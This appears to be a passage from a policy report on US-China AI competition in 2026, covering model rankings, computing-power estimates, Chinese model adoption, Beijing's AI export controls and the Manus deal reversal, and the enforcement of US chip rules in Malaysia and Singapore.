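Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, came closer to the leading American models than earlier Chinese models had. A day later it ranked third on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026). On 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The outside ranking is better evidence because developers choose which of their own results to publish.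 American agencies accuse Moonshot of training K3 partly on Fable 5's answers. If they are right, some of K3's progress depended on the American model.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. This is a serious omission when measuring a national lead, because a company can use such a model in its own research for months.

### China's share of computing power

The most detailed public count of AI computing power by country, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025), is now rather old. It covers about 500 large AI systems. The United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance in March 2025 and China had about 15 per cent. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and Chinese owners disclose less than American ones.

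The count also assigns each machine to the country where it is located, so ByteDance's rented B200s in Malaysia would add to Malaysia's share. It cannot measure the effect of a rule on offshore rentals, because China's share would exclude the rented chips both before and after the rule.

Rhodium Group's projections for 2027 fit that purpose better because they concern what Chinese companies can use. They put the American advantage at 6-fold under current policy, or 12-fold with strict enforcement and no H200 licences. Expressed as a share of the two countries' combined total, the Chinese part would be:

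1 ÷ (1 + 6) ≈ 14 per cent

1 ÷ (1 + 12) ≈ 8 per cent

The first figure is close to the 2025 count of 15 out of 90, or about 17 per cent. The agreement is only weak evidence that the figures are right, because the two estimates measure different things.

### What Chinese developers say they lack

Chinese developers have been fairly open about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model said the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computation to train it. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned, and blamed the supply of AI chips.

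Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American developers could devote enormous amounts of computing power to research on their next models, while his team used most of what it had to serve existing customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years at 20 per cent or less.

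These statements are consistent with one another over two years, though executives may have reasons to stress the shortage, since it excuses weak results and supports requests for state help. Lin spoke ten months before the rule on data centres, when Alibaba could still rent abroad without limit. Even legal rentals had not given it enough chips, so a rule that restricts them should hurt, though the companies' statements don't show how much.

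### Whether customers are moving to Chinese models

Critics argue that the restrictions drive customers to Chinese suppliers, and the evidence they cite most often is the growth of Chinese open models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Chinese open models' share of weekly traffic rose from as little as 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks a year later, and averaged about 13 per cent over the year.

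*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models made up about 17 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, in the year to August 2025, compared with just under 16 per cent for American models.

OpenRouter's data cover only the requests that pass through it. They exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, companies that buy from a developer or a large cloud provider, and anyone who runs a downloaded model privately. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare prices, so they are more likely than most to try a cheap Chinese model. Hugging Face counts downloads, including repeated automatic ones, but does not record whether anyone then used the model.

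Counting tokens also exaggerates the money involved. Suppose Chinese models handle 30 per cent of the tokens on a service and cost a tenth as much per token as the American models that handle the rest. Their share of spending is:

(0.30 × 0.1) ÷ (0.30 × 0.1 + 0.70) ≈ 0.04

They would earn about 4 per cent of the revenue. American developers would still have lost business, because some of those customers would otherwise have paid for an American model.

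None of this shows that American restrictions caused the change. A company in Berlin is free to buy from either OpenAI or DeepSeek, and Reuters attributes the growth of Chinese models abroad to lower prices and better performance (*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, AsiaOne, 2026). The shutdown of Fable 5 in June probably gave some foreign customers a reason to want a model that Washington can't shut down, but the usage figures above predate it.

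The restrictions protect Chinese developers from American competition inside China. Beijing also protects them by requiring companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public, and it has approved none of the leading American ones. American developers have therefore lost more sales from Chinese businesses that use an API than from Chinese consumers.

For computing power, the objection depends on the supply of Chinese chips. Few are available for now, so Malaysian data centres are unlikely to switch quickly. Tan's longer-term concern is more plausible. He expects the market for renting space, power and cooling in South-East Asian data centres to grow 42 per cent faster than elsewhere over the next five to seven years. If operators there adopt Chinese chips once they are plentiful, they may also adopt Chinese technical standards and data rules.

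### What American companies lose

The largest reported losses come from the chip ban itself. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in the quarter to April 2025 after Washington required licences for the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed for China. Nvidia said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth.

Anthropic has given the clearest figure of any model developer for lost revenue. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the loss was $300 million to $500 million a year, it equalled 2 to 4 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time, which was $14 billion. No export rule required Anthropic to accept this loss.

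Figures for American cloud providers are harder to find. Tan says they are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The November rule limits what they can rent to Chinese customers but exempts them from the country licences that local competitors now need. An American provider in Johor may lose Tencent as a customer but gain a Malaysian bank whose local supplier can't get chips.

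The contracts known to be at risk mostly belong to foreign operators, such as the Japanese company that has a $1.2 billion deal with Tencent. Nvidia stands to lose future sales to these operators, but it can sell the same processors to buyers elsewhere as long as demand exceeds supply. The loss would become serious if supply caught up.

Investors' losses are the least visible, because nobody records the deals that funds decided not to make. MiniMax's shares more than doubled on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026, which suggests the kind of gain an American fund could have missed by staying out of an earlier private round. But the same fund could also have backed one of the many start-ups that failed.

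### Whether the lead is worth the sales

Supporters of the restrictions reply that a longer lead is worth much more than the lost sales. Reuters wrote in October that chip controls had so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, while Chinese competitors were finding workarounds. It did not estimate how much of the lead was due to the controls.

Rhodium's projections allow a rough calculation. Moving from a 6-fold to a 12-fold American advantage would halve the computing power of Chinese companies relative to American ones. Epoch has estimated that the computation used to train the largest models grows four- to fivefold each year. At 4.5-fold growth, the time it takes to double is:

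ln 2 ÷ ln 4.5 ≈ 0.46 years

Halving China's relative computing power would therefore set its developers back by five or six months if progress depended on computation alone. But developers could recover some of that time through better methods or distillation. The calculation also assumes that the largest training runs grow and shrink in line with total computing power. The rule on rentals would account for only part of the delay.

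Still, a delay of even two or three months would be large compared with the average gap of seven months. Outside chip sales, the direct cost so far looks small for companies of this size. Tan reports that supporters of the restrictions also argue that Chinese developers could take a large part of the world market if they use American computing power to match American models sooner and more cheaply. On this view, refusing to rent to them protects more revenue than it loses.

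That argument is weaker for customers who can wait. If an open model matches today's best closed model in four months, a cost-conscious company can use the open one then. The lead matters more to a government worried about cyberattacks, because a few months may be enough to repair the flaws that a new model can find.

### Beijing's controls on exporting AI

China has begun to restrict what its own companies send abroad. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those whose export is prohibited or restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that companies could not export 14 of them and would need permission to export the other 26. The prohibitions would cover the core technology of large models trained on the country's most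 sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information systems.

The controls apply to moving the technology itself abroad. The commerce ministry says access through APIs, websites and apps would remain unrestricted even if the underlying model is on the list. Beijing thus distinguishes between possessing a model and using it, much as American export law did for cloud services. A company in Ohio could keep sending requests to DeepSeek's servers, but DeepSeek might need permission to install an unpublished model on a server there.

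Under the current draft, open models would get simplified licences, and the controls would not cover technology that is already public. The draft therefore poses little threat to the American start-ups that objected to a ban on Chinese models. But they depend on future releases, which Beijing could use licensing to delay or refuse.

One part of the system, in force since 16 October, already requires exporters to register certain transfers of technology abroad. Six days later, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). It also said that AI companies could continue selling their products "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

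Earlier reports had suggested much stricter rules. In July, unnamed sources said that officials had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI and discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) says that the meetings also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The October draft contains no general limit on foreign access, and its exemption for APIs suggests a more open approach.

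Retaliation alone does not explain the draft. The commerce ministry cited the danger of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself, and Anthropic's Mythos models had alarmed both Chinese and American officials. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times say China now has technology worth protecting. American officials have given similar reasons for their own controls. In September, the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, so their export controls have not ended official contact on safety.

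### Manus and American money

Beijing acted most forcefully against Meta's purchase of Manus, the start-up whose funding by Benchmark had tested the American investment rule. Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Although Manus had moved to Singapore, the Chinese authorities ordered the companies to undo the deal on national security grounds. Meta said the purchase had complied fully with the law.

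On 11 August 2026, Manus announced that it would become independent again, citing "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). Some users lost data in the separation. In the state-owned China Daily, Zhang's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the split a rare unwinding of a prominent international technology deal.

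Manus's founders have regained control of the company, but its final ownership was still unclear at the start of September, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). Early investors, including Tencent, the Chinese fund ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital's Chinese business), had reportedly planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) adds that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

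The case shows that moving to Singapore does not free a Chinese-founded company from the US or Chinese government. The Treasury asked Benchmark about its investment, and Beijing reversed the sale that would have let investors cash out. Since venture funds depend on such sales, Beijing's decision may discourage American investment in Chinese founders as much as the Treasury's rule does. The decision also makes the rule's effect harder to measure.

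Press reports in 2026, citing unnamed sources, said that Chinese officials had also told leading AI companies to refuse American capital unless the government approved it. No published rule confirms this. If the reports are right, Washington's proposed ban on private investment in Chinese AI would forbid deals that Beijing was already blocking.

### Domestic chips and threats of retaliation

Beijing also presses its companies to use Chinese processors. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30 per cent complete. Tan describes Beijing's response to the offer of H200s as lukewarm and says Beijing was reportedly considering its own limits on chip imports. In September 2026 the licensed chips were still not reaching Chinese buyers, according to *The last Trump-Xi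 AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

This pressure makes it harder to estimate the effect of the American rules. When a Chinese company has too few Nvidia chips, the cause may be American licensing rules, a Chinese instruction or both. The pressure also weakens the claim that American restrictions alone are driving China to build its own chips, since Beijing discouraged purchases even when Washington permitted them. The American restrictions still help Huawei by guaranteeing it customers, including some who would rather buy from Nvidia.

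China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but named none, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days after those statements, on the day the rule took effect. Both said relations should remain stable, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

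The threat is credible because China has carried out such threats before, most recently with rare earths in 2025. Tan notes that China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need.

| Chinese measure | Position in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of certain technology transfers abroad | In force since 16 October | Official announcement |
| Export limits on 23 AI technologies | Proposed; comments closed 15 November | Official draft |
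| Reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus | Carried out | Company statement |
| General limits on foreign access to the best models | Discussed in July; absent from the October draft | Unnamed sources |
| Government approval for American investment in AI companies | Unconfirmed | Unnamed sources |
| Pressure to use domestic chips | In effect, largely through private instructions | Press reports and analysts |
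| Retaliation for the November rule | Threatened | Official statement |

### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia has the most to lose from the November rule. Investors have put nearly $100 billion into its data centres since 2021. In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit of approved investment, or 35.2 per cent of the national total, according to *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026).

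Malaysia's government has chosen to cooperate. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that operators should comply, and that Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify the licensing rules and how they treat services to third parties. He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants illegally re-exporting chips and "cannot simply accuse" anyone without names and shipping documents, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

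A few days later, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand over the risk that they would divert advanced hardware. Megaspeed has denied circumventing the controls. Malaysia's trade ministry directed that data centre operators not host the seven entities, lease them space or provide them with services. This went further than an American export blacklist, which does not bar landlords from leasing space to a listed company. One of the seven, Speedmatrix, had reportedly run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026).

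Investors reacted at once, and shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the data centre business, fell by as much as 19 per cent on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A property consultant told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the capacity that operators had signed for across South-East Asia "may not happen".

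That forecast comes from one anonymous person, who also said that operators may sign up for large amounts of electricity before demand for AI arrives, because locking in the price can be worth more than the penalty for not using it. Signed capacity is therefore an uncertain guide to real demand, and some of the missing half might never have been built.

American investment helps explain Malaysia's caution. American companies were its largest foreign investors in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit across all sectors, compared with about 38 billion from China. Malaysia would endanger that American investment if it defied Washington to keep Chinese tenants.

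Singapore has taken a similar position but stresses its independence more. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would help American officials carry out checks and act against companies that use Singapore to evade the rules. He also said that most of the chips sold through Singapore never enter it. According to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026), the country accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but only 1 per cent of the use of its chips. This is largely because companies buy through Singapore offices and have the goods sent elsewhere, so the gap is not in itself a sign of smuggling.

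On 17 November, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler of BIS, and the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law, according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026). Neither government has openly turned to Chinese suppliers, the outcome that critics of the restrictions feared. This is only weak evidence against the critics, because a few weeks is too short to replace a data centre's chips.

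### BIS's capacity to enforce the rules

BIS needs this help because it has few people abroad, and it was struggling to enforce its hardware controls even before the November rule added to its work. The Center for a New American Security found in 2025 that a single export control officer covered South-East Asia and Australia. Malaysia alone has 117 data centre projects. At one inspection a week, an officer would need more than two years to visit them all, and counting the chips in a building doesn't show who is using them remotely from China.

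Licensing has also been slow. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck at BIS, and one official called it the longest backlog in more than 30 years. Congress has since raised the agency's budget by about 23 per cent, to $235 million for fiscal 2026. But new staff take time to train, and data centres with large Chinese customers need their licences by 17 February 2027.

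The Megaspeed case gives some idea of the pace of enforcement. American officials began investigating the company in 2024. In June 2025 BIS inspected its goods and documents in Singapore, with the Singaporean government's help. The company was blacklisted 17 months later.
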